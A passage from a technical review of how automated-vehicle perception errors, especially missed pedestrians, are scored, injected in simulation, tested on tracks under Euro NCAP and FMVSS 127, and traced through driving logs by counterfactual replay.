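The reason is a loose collision filter, which keeps an error if the automated vehicle and the object could collide within five seconds under assumed limits on their acceleration and braking. It ignores lanes and road edges, and it kept 98 per cent of the misses. On nuScenes, roughly 90 per cent of the missed cars counted as critical were off the automated vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter filter, which assumes that each road user follows a single predicted course, cut the critical misses on nuScenes from 2,946 to 47.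 However, it may also discard a vehicle that is about to turn into the automated vehicle's path.

The study covered only cars and trucks, and choosing a filter would be harder for pedestrians. A strict filter could discard someone about to step off the kerb, while a loose one would keep nearly everyone on the pavement. The rule for matching detections to real objects would also need to change, because it allows position errors of up to two metres, enough to place a pedestrian on the pavement when she is in the lane.

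Kaul and colleagues did not test whether the high-scoring errors would lead to collisions. They recommend using the metrics to find cases to investigate, not to certify a system as safe.

### Scores designed for pedestrians

Time to collision is a poor guide to which pedestrians matter, because it assumes everyone keeps their current course. A pedestrian walking along the kerb has no predicted collision until she turns towards the road.

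*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tests existing metrics for identifying critical pedestrians on DeepAccident, a collection of simulated crashes. Time to collision flagged only 3 per cent of the critical pedestrians. Another metric, based on the time between an evasive manoeuvre and a collision, flagged 97 per cent, but 91 per cent of the pedestrians it flagged were not critical.

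Their own metric, CVRU, calculates the area each pedestrian could reach, assuming a fast walk of 2.8 metres per second and allowing for sudden turns. It flags a pedestrian if this area overlaps the area the car could reach, or if the pedestrian is on the road ahead within twice the car's braking distance. CVRU found 45 per cent of the critical pedestrians, and 96 per cent of those it flagged were critical.

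That is much better than time to collision, but it still leaves out more than half of the critical pedestrians. The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers calculated them instead of observing who was in danger. One of their two labelling methods draws a reachable area around each pedestrian much as CVRU does, which may favour the metric.

CVRU identifies which pedestrians matter but does not estimate how much harm missing them could cause. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the criticality of each missed object by the likely severity of a collision, which for a pedestrian depends on the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. The worst miss has 16 times the weight of an ordinary one, so it still shows in the score when most other detections are correct.

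In one simulated example, a car approached an intersection without detecting the vehicle that was about to hit it from the left. The F1 score, an average of precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93, while the safety score for detected objects fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames. The safety score worked as intended in this example, but the simulation used a statistical model of a sensor, and the missed road user was not a pedestrian.

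A weakness of EPSM's rule for pedestrians is that the distance at which it treats someone as fully critical doesn't depend on the car's speed. The threshold is the distance the pedestrian walks in four seconds, which is about 5.6 metres at a normal pace and zero for someone standing still in the lane. A car at 50 km/h covers 5.6 metres in 0.4 seconds, so by the time a miss becomes fully critical, it is too late to stop.

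Tests can also score the braking itself. *HABIT* (2025), a set of simulated driving tests with pedestrians, includes a False Positive Braking Rate, which is the share of braking events in which no pedestrian crosses. This rate also counts sensible braking for someone who then stops at the kerb as a false positive.

### Finding where a miss would matter

Scores based on true objects can't be computed on the road, where the car has only its own detections. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use the planner to find where an undetected object would matter. Their software first processes the camera image quickly at low resolution. It then adds a hypothetical object at one position after another and checks whether the planner would act differently. Where it would, the software examines that part of the image at higher resolution. It also rechecks the detections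 that led to the current action, in case they are false.

Their main planner chooses between keeping speed, decelerating and braking hard. It decelerates if stopping short of an object requires a deceleration of at least 1 metre per second squared, and brakes hard if it requires 3.5 or more. If the car is travelling at 30 km/h, a stationary object within about 35 metres would make it decelerate, ignoring the response delay. If it is already decelerating at that speed, only an object within about 10 metres would change its action. If it is braking hard, another object would not change its action, but a false detection could be the reason it is braking.

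The researchers compared the resulting actions with those from examining the whole image at higher resolution. Across three sets of recorded drives, the actions matched in 97.5 to 98.7 per cent of frames, and the method used about a quarter as many pixels. Even the quick look alone led to the same action in 79 to 93 per cent of frames. These percentages are high partly because most frames require no braking.

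They also scored whole braking episodes, counting an episode as missed if the system never braked during it. On nuScenes, when the system examined the whole image at higher resolution, it caught 69 per cent of the episodes that required braking, and 61 per cent of its own braking episodes were justified. At the camera's full resolution, with 2.7 times as many pixels, those figures were 65 and 67 per cent. The extra detail therefore reduced false braking but did not help the system catch more of the required episodes.

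The method worked less well for pedestrians and cyclists. It recovered 24 to 45 per cent of those that the quick look missed and that required braking on their own, depending on the collection, compared with 41 to 75 per cent of all such objects. The planner considers only objects within 1.2 metres of the centre of the car's path. It would not react to a pedestrian waiting on the kerb, so nothing prompts the software to look for one there.

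### Do the scores predict collisions?

*Open-loop* testing scores a system's outputs against recorded data. *Closed-loop* testing, in which the system's actions change what happens next, is needed to find out whether those scores predict collisions. Open-loop scores are popular because they are much faster to calculate. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023), calculating them took about four minutes, while a driving test of one detector took three days.

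Schreier and colleagues put 16 lidar detectors into the same driving system and ran each one on 36 simulated routes in heavy traffic. They then measured how closely the detectors' scores correlated with the number of collisions.

| Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, with more weight for nearby objects | 0.96 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.90 |
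| Average shift in the planned path | 0.77 |
| Shift in the end point of the planned path | 0.65 |

Average precision predicted collisions better than either score based on the planner. This result is compatible with the case against average precision because comparing detectors is a different task from comparing errors. A detector that misses few objects overall will usually miss few in the car's path as well, so average precision can identify the safer of two detectors without showing which miss would cause a crash. Giving more weight to nearby objects helps because those are the ones a car is most likely to hit.

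With only 16 detectors, the correlations are uncertain. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 0.97 for average precision and from 0.44 to 0.92 for the average shift in the path. Eight of the detectors were half-trained versions of the other eight, which makes differences in quality larger and easier to detect. Schreier and colleagues used one planner throughout and did not test PKL itself. Their results are therefore a reason not to rely on planner-based scores alone, but they don't show that such scores are useless.

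Evidence from complete driving systems is mixed. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight systems and found no significant correlation between closed-loop performance and the distance between the planned and recorded paths. A combined score for safety and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance. The part of that score that measures collisions had a correlation of only 0.45, because most systems scored close to the maximum on it.

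*iPad* (2025) compared 20 training snapshots of one driving system and found that those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. This may be because the other road users in the open-loop test followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. In real traffic, a driver behind might brake when the car slows down, and a pedestrian might stop if the car keeps going. Comparing complete systems also varies perception and planning together. To isolate the effect of a missed pedestrian, researchers have to remove that pedestrian from the perception output while keeping the planner and the traffic the same.

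## Injecting perception errors in simulation

*Fault injection* means adding an error on purpose to see what it causes. Researchers first run a traffic scenario in a simulator with perception working normally. They then repeat it with the same traffic and planner but add one error. If the car brakes later, comes closer to another road user or hits someone, the error is the likely cause.

In the earlier example, a pedestrian appears 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the car responds after 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops about 9 metres short of her. If the software leaves her off the object list for the first 0.5 seconds, the car brakes half a second later and stops less than 2 metres short. A count of collisions would not show this lost margin, so researchers also record the minimum distance. If the omission lasts 0.7 seconds, the car hits her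 at about 14 km/h. With the same omission, the car would still stop more than 30 metres short if she had appeared 60 metres ahead.

### What researchers change, and where

A simulator stores the position of every object, so it can give the planner a correct list of objects, and researchers can then change any entry in that list.

| Injected error | What the software changes | Typical real cause | What matters most |
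|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Deletes one object | The detector's score is too low | Duration and distance |
| Blind region | Deletes everything in one sector of the view | A dirty lens or a badly placed sensor | Direction and width |
| Delay | Passes on an old list | An overloaded computer | Length of the delay and closing speed |
| Position drift | Shifts or rotates positions | A sensor knocked out of alignment | Size and direction |
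| Wrong class | Changes the label | The classifier confuses two types | The planner's rules for each type |
| Phantom object | Adds an object | A shadow or reflection | Distance, duration and traffic behind |

A rotation of only 5 degrees shifts the detected position of a pedestrian 40 metres away by 3.5 metres to the side, about the width of a lane. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups misses with the distance and speed errors that make a dangerous situation look safe. Phantom pedestrians belong with the errors that make a safe situation look dangerous. An experiment on position drift therefore needs errors in both directions, since placing a pedestrian too far away delays braking and placing her too close makes it happen too early.

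The result also depends on whether the error enters before or after the tracker. If the software deletes a pedestrian's detections in two frames before they reach the tracker, the tracker may fill in the missing positions, and the planner receives an almost unchanged list. If it deletes her from the tracker's output instead, the list the planner receives for those two frames doesn't include her.

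The effect of a distance error also depends on whether the software injects it before or after the tracker. If the software lengthens every distance by 20 per cent before the tracker, the closing speed is also 20 per cent too high, because the tracker calculates speed from successive positions. The time to collision is therefore still correct. If the software lengthens the distance by 20 per cent after the tracker and leaves the speed unchanged, an emergency brake set to act 1.2 seconds before collision acts when 1.0 seconds remain.

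### Results from one intersection

Nascimento and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments and call the injected errors hallucinations. They simulated the traffic in OpenDS, an open-source driving simulator, and ran the car's control software in MATLAB. The automated car started 250 metres from an intersection without traffic lights. Five vehicles with right of way started about 270 metres away on the cross street and accelerated to as much as 54 km/h. The controller predicted when the intersection would be free and adjusted the car's speed so that it would arrive in the middle of a gap in the traffic.

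There were 8,695 baseline runs without an injected error and 9,661 runs with one. Simulated sensor noise stayed on in every run, so perception was imperfect even in the baseline. Injecting errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09. The published figures imply that about 1.3 per cent of baseline runs ended in a collision, compared with about 3.9 per cent of runs with an injected error.

| Injected error | Odds of collision relative to baseline | 95% interval | Approximate share of runs with a collision |
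|---|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 | 3.91 to 6.88 | 6.3% |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 3.69 to 6.54 | 6.0% |
| Rotated positions | 2.52 | 1.94 to 3.27 | 3.2% |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 | 1.53 to 3.17 | 2.8% |
| Delay | 1.81 | 1.11 to 2.81 | 2.3% |
| Wrong distances | 1.46 | 0.68 to 2.74 | 1.9% |

The last column is calculated from the published odds. Wrong labels were not among the six types.

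Effects varied widely within each type of error. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds, in which a crossing vehicle at 54 km/h travels 8.7 metres, tripled the odds. Rotating positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while no rotation to the left had a clear effect. This difference probably reflects the layout of the test, since the cross traffic came from the left.

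Altering the third crossing vehicle, by hiding it or adding a phantom in its place, reduced the odds of a collision to 0.24 times the baseline. That is about three collisions in some 970 runs, compared with about 12 expected at the baseline rate. A likely explanation is that the error made the controller choose a different gap, which happened to be safer. The result does not show that missing a third vehicle is generally harmless.

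The averages in the table also understate the collision rate in runs where an error occurs. In half of the test conditions, the error was "permanent". The software decided at random, once at the start of each run, whether to switch it on, with a probability of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 per cent, so only about 18 per cent of these runs would have contained the error. If the rest crashed at the baseline rate, about a fifth of the runs with an active permanent error ended in a collision.

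The results for minimum distance are harder to accept. The car's average closest approach to another vehicle fell from 8.62 metres in the baseline to 7.02 metres with injection on, and by 1.73 metres in the permanent condition. But if only 18 per cent of those runs contained an error, the average could have fallen by at most about 1.6 metres, even if the distance in every affected run had been zero. The reduction was also about as large at a probability of 1 per cent as at 25 per cent.

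Switching on the injection software seems to have changed the runs in some other way, perhaps through the timing of the control loop. The collision results don't show the same problem. The odds of a collision were not clearly different from the baseline at probabilities of 1 and 5 per cent, then rose steadily to 8.53 times the baseline at 50 per cent. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often each error was actually active.

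### Losing a vehicle for less than a second

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, from December 2025, covers much shorter losses than the intersection study, where a permanent error lasted for the whole run. It tested adaptive cruise control and AEB in six kinds of traffic, with 120 baseline runs for each kind. No baseline run of motorway following ended in a collision.

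Losing track of the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3 per cent of the study's motorway runs, because the controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared and braked an average of 0.6 seconds after the true distance had crossed the braking threshold. The AEB was set to act at a time to collision of 1.2 seconds, so a 0.6-second delay uses half the available time.

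In the same simulator, a phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of motorway runs, and in most of these it lasted less than 0.3 seconds. No run with a phantom ended in a collision, but the gap between vehicles often became dangerously short. When detections came and went from frame to frame, the car alternately braked and accelerated in about half of the runs, even though each error was small.

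The study then tested three changes to the controller but none to perception. The first required an obstacle to be present for three frames before emergency braking, and cut false emergency braking by 63.7 per cent. This rule does not help when a vehicle has just reappeared, and may further delay the response to it. The second change addressed dropouts more directly by slowing the automated vehicle whenever perception became unstable. It reduced collisions in motorway following from 27.3 to 9.4 per cent but made journeys 6.8 per cent longer. The third limited how abruptly the braking could vary, which mainly reduced repeated braking and accelerating.

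The exact percentages are less convincing than the mechanism, because one baseline figure seems inconsistent with the AEB's threshold. Emergency braking occurred in 6.1 per cent of the baseline runs, yet the lowest time to collision in any of them was 1.6 seconds, above the 1.2 seconds at which the AEB was supposed to act. The controller's own estimate of time to collision may have differed from the true value, but the study does not explain the discrepancy.

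### Modelling how errors persist

If a loss of 0.4 seconds can cause a crash, the next thing to establish is how often perception loses an object for that long. A *perception error model* is a statistical description of how often and in what way perception errs. In simulation, it replaces the sensors and detectors:

perceived world = real world + error

A perception error model can give an object the wrong distance, change its label or remove it. Running the model takes much less computation than simulating a camera and detector, and researchers can vary one property of the errors while keeping the others fixed.

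*PEM* (2023) points out that a flickering detection may be less dangerous than a steadier one if its gaps are shorter. The average miss rate does not show this, so an earlier study, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), used a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends on the present one. The two states were "detected" and "missed". The researchers chose the share of time an object spent in each state and the average time before a switch, up to 10 seconds. They ran each experiment at least 30 times because the errors were random.

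Long gaps in detection are much more common when misses cluster in consecutive frames than when they are independent. Suppose a detector working at ten frames a second misses a visible pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, a gap of at least five frames occurs about once in three hours of viewing. If the miss rate is the same but gaps last five frames on average, gaps of at least five frames occur almost 300 times an hour. A simulation with independent errors could therefore have the correct miss rate but almost never produce the kind of gap that leads to a crash.

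In the study by Nascimento and colleagues, the software decided at random in every control cycle whether to inject an "intermittent" error. A cycle lasted 14.5 milliseconds on average. Even at a probability of 50 per cent, the chance that an error would continue for 28 cycles in a row, or about 0.4 seconds, was roughly 1 in 270 million. The study thus tested very short errors and errors that lasted for the whole run, but almost nothing in between, such as missing a person who is hidden for a second behind a passing cyclist.

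The same 2020 study included an experiment in which the detector found every obstacle in every frame, but the tracker sometimes lost an obstacle's record. The tracker then treated the obstacle as new, which made its speed harder to calculate. An error model that only deletes objects would not reproduce this error, because no object is missing from the list.

Some error models start from the objects present in the scene, so they have difficulty producing detections of pedestrians who aren't there. Newer models learn from recorded data how errors develop over time, but they can only reproduce what the recordings contain. A model built from daytime driving is therefore poor at predicting errors in detecting pedestrians who wear reflective clothing at night.

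### Choosing control settings for imperfect perception

An error model can also help engineers design the controller. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one to calculate settings for adaptive cruise control. Their model combines a Markov chain for missed detections with random noise in the measured distance and speed.

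In the first tests, each miss lasted 0.25 seconds on average, and about two seconds of normal detection passed before the next one. The distance to the car ahead was therefore missing 11 per cent of the time. During a miss, the controller could still use a noisier estimate of the difference in speed. The calculation produced one rule for each state:

- **Detected:** acceleration = −2.61 × distance error − 1.76 × closing speed
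- **Missed:** acceleration = −2.52 × closing speed

The distance error is how many metres too close the car is to the vehicle ahead. If the car is 1 metre too close and closing at 1 metre per second, it brakes at 4.4 m/s² when it detects that vehicle and at 2.5 m/s² when it does not.

To find such settings, the method gives the car's errors in distance and speed a combined score, with different weights for the two states. The settings are acceptable if, on average over the random misses and noise,

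rate of change of the score ≤ −γ × (squared error) + c

Here γ is a positive number that describes how strongly the controller corrects errors, and c describes the disturbance from noise. When the error is large, the first term dominates and the score falls, but noise can stop the score from falling further once the error is small. The average squared error therefore stays below a fixed limit. The controller cannot correct the distance during a missed detection, but the system can remain stable if the misses end soon enough.

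The researchers then made the vehicle ahead vary its speed and raised the miss rate, so that the distance measurement was missing 43 per cent of the time. Their controller kept following the vehicle. They compared it with a standard model of human car-following, a rule-based controller and a learned one. These three failed to keep a stable distance, and collisions occurred within several seconds. The comparison supports taking misses into account when choosing the settings, although it covers only one task and three alternatives.

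Stability is also a weaker guarantee than safety, because a limit on the average squared error does not rule out a collision in a single run. The method assumes that engineers know the miss rate and the noise in advance, but Yan and colleagues acknowledge that both change with weather, traffic and light. The method does not cover a constant bias, such as distances that are always overestimated. It also could not help with a pedestrian the system has never detected, because the rule for misses needs an estimate of her speed.

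### The same failure rate in different places

A miss rate that is acceptable on one kind of road may be too high on another. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, using a *stochastic model*, which describes events that happen at random. The modelled car moves between eight situations, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is travelling above or below 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. The researchers used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move from one situation to another.

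They assumed that perception initially misses one hazard in 1,000 and detects it after a short delay, which may be too late. When this could happen in any of the four situations with a hazard, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was about 1 in 1,000. They then allowed the failure in only one situation at a time. At high speed, the same failure rate caused serious accidents more often between intersections than at them. At low speed, it caused minor accidents more often at intersections.

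The frequency of hazards probably explains much of the difference at high speed. In the recordings, cars went from steady fast driving to fast braking 2,870 times between intersections and only twice within intersections. Predicting where accidents would happen therefore requires knowing how often hazards occur in each place, as well as the failure rate per hazard.

The ranking does not apply to pedestrians. The model covers collisions between four-wheeled vehicles and counts every accident below 54 km/h as minor, but on the injury curve described earlier, a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h has about a 50 per cent risk of severe injury. A version for pedestrians would need a different threshold and data on where people cross, and it might well give slow city intersections the highest priority.

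The researchers also had to assume values for some steps in the model, such as how often a car that notices a hazard late goes on to crash. When they varied both perception and the car's response to detected hazards, the response had a much larger effect. With the more reliable response, raising the probability of a perception failure from one in a million to one in 100,000 made almost no difference. But these probabilities are far lower than the miss rates of current detectors, so the result doesn't mean that perception hardly matters.

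### A target that appears in the car's path

The hidden-pedestrian simulations described earlier often assume perfect detection once the person is in view. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, published in November 2026, comes closer to combining a hidden pedestrian with imperfect perception. Its target was 0.5 by 0.4 metres, about the size of a person from above, and was invisible until it entered the car's path. The 200,000 simulated crossings covered car speeds of 3 to 30 km/h and target speeds of 0.5 to 3 metres per second.

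The simulation kept the real positions separate from the data the emergency brake received. Lidar scans arrived ten times a second, and the software added noise to the measurements. The brake received no valid speed for the target in the first two scans after it appeared, and the track counted as stable only after three. At first, the brake could therefore respond only to the target's position.

Each crossing also had two comparison runs. In one, the car never braked, which showed whether there was any danger. In the other, it braked at the first scan in which the target was visible. If the car still hit the target in that run, the researchers classed the collision as unavoidable and left it out when counting the collisions that braking could have prevented.

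A person who steps out from behind a van is usually visible for a moment before reaching the car's path, so the experiment is harsher than most real streets in that respect. But the noise was independent from scan to scan and nothing covered the target after it appeared, which made the test easier. The experiment also didn't compare the same crossings with and without an added dropout, which would show how many more pedestrians a car hits if it loses them again just after they appear.

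### People who react and planners that differ

The simulated target crossed at a constant speed whatever the car did. A real pedestrian might stop, jump back or start running, so the simulation may produce some collisions that would not happen in reality and miss others that would. This matters less when the pedestrian appears very late. Someone who steps out one metre from the car's path at 1.5 metres per second reaches it in about 0.7 seconds, which leaves little time to notice the car and stop. If the pedestrian has been in view for several seconds, their reaction could easily determine whether the car hits them.

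*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* notes that in closed-loop tests, the car can also compensate for an error by replanning. For example, a car that misses someone for half a second may brake harder afterwards. Whether it does depends on its planner, as do almost all the results described here. *PEM* gives the example of one planner that handles phantoms well but wrong labels badly, and another that does the opposite. Tests of a controller that waits for gaps at an intersection are therefore weak evidence of how a car would respond to a child at the kerb.

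Researchers can reduce this problem by repeating an experiment with several planners, including the one that will drive the real vehicle. They also need to inject errors in combination. Pham Cong and colleagues describe a case in which two objects each justify hard braking, so removing either one does not change the car's action, but removing both might. If two children are crossing together, a test that deletes one child at a time could make each miss look harmless, even though low sun might hide both from the camera at once.

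## Tracing the cause of a braking failure on test tracks and in driving logs

In a simulation, researchers choose an error and observe its effect on braking, but on a test track or after a crash they start with how the vehicle braked and have to work out which error, if any, caused it.

### A child from behind parked cars

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) includes a test in which a child-sized dummy comes out from behind two dark-coloured parked vehicles. A small family car stands next to the dummy's path, with a small SUV behind it. The car under test approaches at 10 to 60 km/h, in steps of 10, by day and at night. The laboratory times the dummy so that, without braking, the car would hit it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way across the car's front, which gives 36 combinations of speed, lighting and impact point.

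The protocol describes the child as running, but the dummy moves at 5 km/h, which is walking pace. The dummy takes 0.72 seconds to cover a metre, and a car at 60 km/h travels 12 metres in that time. The time the car has to respond also depends on the impact point. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, the dummy walks 0.9 metres further to reach the three-quarter point than the quarter point, which gives the car about 0.65 seconds longer.

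The score depends on the impact speed. The protocol gives these bands for a test at 60 km/h:

| Impact speed | Share of the marks |
|---|---|
| No contact | 100% |
| Up to 10 km/h | 75% |
| 10 to 20 km/h | 50% |
| 20 to 30 km/h | 25% |
| Above 30 km/h | 0% |

These shares apply to the "standard range" of combinations. In the "extended range", which adds some variation in speed and impact point, any result better than the lowest band earns full marks. The child test is worth 2.5 of the 60 points for frontal collisions.

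The carmaker predicts the result of each of the 36 combinations, either from simulations or as a claim that needs no further evidence. The laboratory then checks only three random standard combinations and two extended ones by day, and the same number at night, allowing a tolerance of 2 km/h. If only one of the three standard runs matches its prediction, the car keeps a third of its predicted score when the predictions came from simulations, and none when they were only claims.

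This check is fairly light, because a carmaker whose predictions are wrong for one combination in ten would still pass all three standard runs about 73 per cent of the time.

### Glare, clothing and other variations

The track conditions exclude many of the causes of error described earlier. The road must be dry, visibility must exceed one kilometre, and there must be no strong shadows. The car must not drive towards or away from direct sun, or pass under bridges or gantries.

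Euro NCAP covers some of these conditions through "robustness layers", variations on its standard tests. In the child test, four of the ten layers change the movement of the dummy or the driver's input. For example, the dummy may move 3 km/h faster, which cuts its time to cover a metre from 0.72 to 0.45 seconds. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies such runs, including an adult crossing test with the pedestrian at 8 km/h.

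The other six layers concern perception and include rain and fog, low sun, headlamp glare, different clothing and different arrangements of the parked cars. The carmaker submits data from real driving for these layers, and the laboratory tests only some of them, on request. Each layer in the child test is worth 0.025 points, so leaving out low sun barely lowers a carmaker's score.

Tests that reward early, hard braking could encourage carmakers to accept more false braking. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h in a test that starts at 40 km/h or above, the carmaker must therefore submit a dossier showing that false braking is rare in real driving. Euro NCAP may check this by testing the car in situations where it should not brake.

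### The US standard and its disputed deadline

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024, will make pedestrian AEB compulsory on new cars and light trucks in the United States. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises its main requirements: cars must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian and up to 90 mph for another vehicle. In the track tests they must avoid contact, whereas a European rating gives partial credit for a slower impact.

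The FMVSS 127 pedestrian tests cover people crossing from either side, standing in the car's path and walking along it, according to the *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* by 4activeSystems, which sells test equipment. In one scenario, the view of the pedestrian is obstructed. The Federal Register records that NHTSA corrected an error in that scenario in November 2024.

Two other tests check for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, which US federal regulations define as a plate that temporarily covers unsafe pavement. In the other, it drives between two vehicles standing outside its path. These tests address the errors described earlier in which a harmless object returns a strong radar echo or an object's position is wrong by some distance sideways. Neither test includes a bridge's shadow or a motorcyclist close behind.

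The standard's false-activation tests allow automatic braking below 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared). The milder slowdowns in the Tesla complaints averaged about 1.5 metres per second squared, so they would pass.

Most manufacturers have to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate by 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. The 2029 date stands until the agency issues a final rule, although NHTSA's headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the extension is already final. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

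NHTSA justifies the delay partly by citing preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency published no pass rates with the announcement, so it is unclear how far the cars fell short. According to Land Line, NHTSA is also concerned that manufacturers might be unable to certify cars in time and so be barred from selling them.

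The carmakers' trade association wants the standard changed as well as delayed. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that the association sued in early 2025, calling the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology, and that its president says that without substantial changes, AEB will make cars brake unpredictably. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and points out that the government is meanwhile speeding up the introduction of automated vehicles that rely on automatic braking.

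In the same proposal, NHTSA has asked for evidence on false braking, which could help settle this dispute. A standard that requires earlier braking need not cause more false braking if perception also improves. The association's prediction is more plausible if carmakers meet the standard only by making vehicles brake on weaker evidence.

### What a track result reveals about the cause

A braking test shows whether the sensors, software, brakes and tyres together performed well enough in one situation, so a failure does not show which part was responsible.

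Euro NCAP requires test-track instruments to take at least 100 measurements a second and record position to within 3 centimetres. To find when AEB activated, the laboratory looks for the first moment at which the car decelerates at more than 3 metres per second squared, then goes back to the point where deceleration first passed 1 metre per second squared. The laboratory therefore records no activation time for a car that slows down but never brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared.

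These measurements cover only the car's external behavior, so late detection and a late decision to brake can look the same. Suppose two cars both start braking 0.9 seconds after the dummy comes into view. One detects the dummy after 0.2 seconds but does not brake until the time to collision falls below a threshold. The other takes 0.7 seconds to detect it and then brakes as soon as it can. Their results are identical, but the first car needs a different braking rule and the second needs a better detector.

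A laboratory can narrow down the cause by changing one condition at a time. If a car stops for the child dummy by day but hits it at night from the same speed, the brakes and tyres are unlikely to be responsible. The detector is the most likely cause, although the software may also be set to require stronger evidence in the dark. To tell these apart, the laboratory needs data from inside the car.

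### Putting the records on one clock

Test laboratories use satellite time to synchronise the measurements of the car and the dummy. An investigator has many more records to synchronise from inside an automated vehicle: raw sensor data, detections, tracks, predicted paths, planned trajectories and brake commands.

Time stamps from different sensors may mark different moments. One camera may stamp a frame when the shutter opens, another when the computer receives the image. If the difference is 0.1 seconds, a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in that time, and the investigator may blame the detector for a delay that arose in the camera's data link. Investigators can check the alignment by finding an event that several sensors recorded, such as a bump that jolted the motion sensor and the camera image together.

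The investigator also needs to know where the pedestrian really was. An annotator can start from a later frame in which she is in full view and trace her back to the first frame in which any part of her is visible. Annotators may disagree about which frame that is, because one may count a few lidar points on her shoulder as "visible" and another may not. A disagreement of two frames changes whether 0.2 seconds of the delay is attributed to the parked car or to the detector.

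Here is an invented log for the earlier example, in which a pedestrian comes into view 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h.

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Lidar | First points on the pedestrian |
| 0.1 to 0.5 s | Detector | Scores of 0.2 to 0.34, below the cut-off of 0.35 |
| 0.6 s | Detector | First score above the cut-off |
| 0.8 s | Tracker | Track confirmed after three detections |
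| 0.9 s | Planner | Full braking requested |
| 1.0 s | Brakes | Braking at 8 m/s² |

The car hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. The first wrong output is at 0.1 seconds, when the detector misses her. The investigator then checks whether this miss changed anything the planner used. It did, because the planner received no pedestrian until 0.8 seconds. If a second detector had already put her on the planner's list of objects, the investigator would have to look for another cause.

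### Replaying the event with one change

*Counterfactual replay* means running a recorded event again with one element changed. The investigator corrects the suspect output, lets the rest of the software respond and checks whether the braking changes. The stopping formula gives these results for the invented log:

| Change | Brakes act after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 s | Impact at about 14 km/h |
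| Detector finds her from 0.1 s | 0.5 s | Stops 6.0 m short |
| Tracker confirms the first detection at once | 0.8 s | Stops 1.8 m short |
| Car approaches at 45 km/h | 1.0 s | Stops 2.7 m short |

Each of the three changes prevents the collision, so the collision depended on the detector, the confirmation rule and the speed. Replay cannot determine which of them was at fault. Deciding that requires judging what the designers should have done and, for the confirmation rule, also counting how often the car would brake falsely without it.

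Replay can also make a real cause look harmless. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian, and the planner has a rule that ignores pedestrians away from crosswalks. Correcting either fault alone changes nothing, so the investigator has to correct both to see that the car would have braked. The opposite mistake is to change several things at once and credit one of them. Uber's re-run of the Tempe crash with newer software had this weakness.

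Before changing anything, the investigator should replay the original event and check that the software brakes as it did on the road. Small differences in computing time can alter the result, so each replay should be run many times. If the unmodified replay ends in a collision in 90 of 100 runs and the corrected one in 5, the correction clearly affects the outcome. An unmodified replay that ends in a collision in only 40 runs does not reproduce the event well.

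Once the corrected car brakes, it is further back than the real car was, and the recorded images no longer match its position. An investigator who replaces the object list can avoid this problem by calculating the pedestrian's position relative to the corrected car. But this replay cannot show whether the detector would have found her from the new position, and it assumes that she would have walked the same way in front of a slowing car.

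### A checklist for following an error to the brakes

Replaying every wrong output in a long log would take too much time, so it helps to rule out errors that could not have affected braking. *SoK*, the 2025 review of sensor attacks, gives rules for how an error moves from one stage to the next. Most of them apply equally to unintentional errors, and they suggest several questions.

- **Did the error survive sensor fusion?** An error in one sensor continues only if it dominates the combined result. If the camera misses a pedestrian but lidar puts her on the list, the miss ends there.
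- **Did it last?** An error has to recur over several frames to affect the tracker, and persist reliably to affect the predicted path.
- **Did the tracker repair it or prolong it?** The tracker can fill a gap in the detections of a real person. It can also fill the gaps between repeated false detections, so that a phantom present in seven frames out of ten reaches the planner as a steady obstacle.
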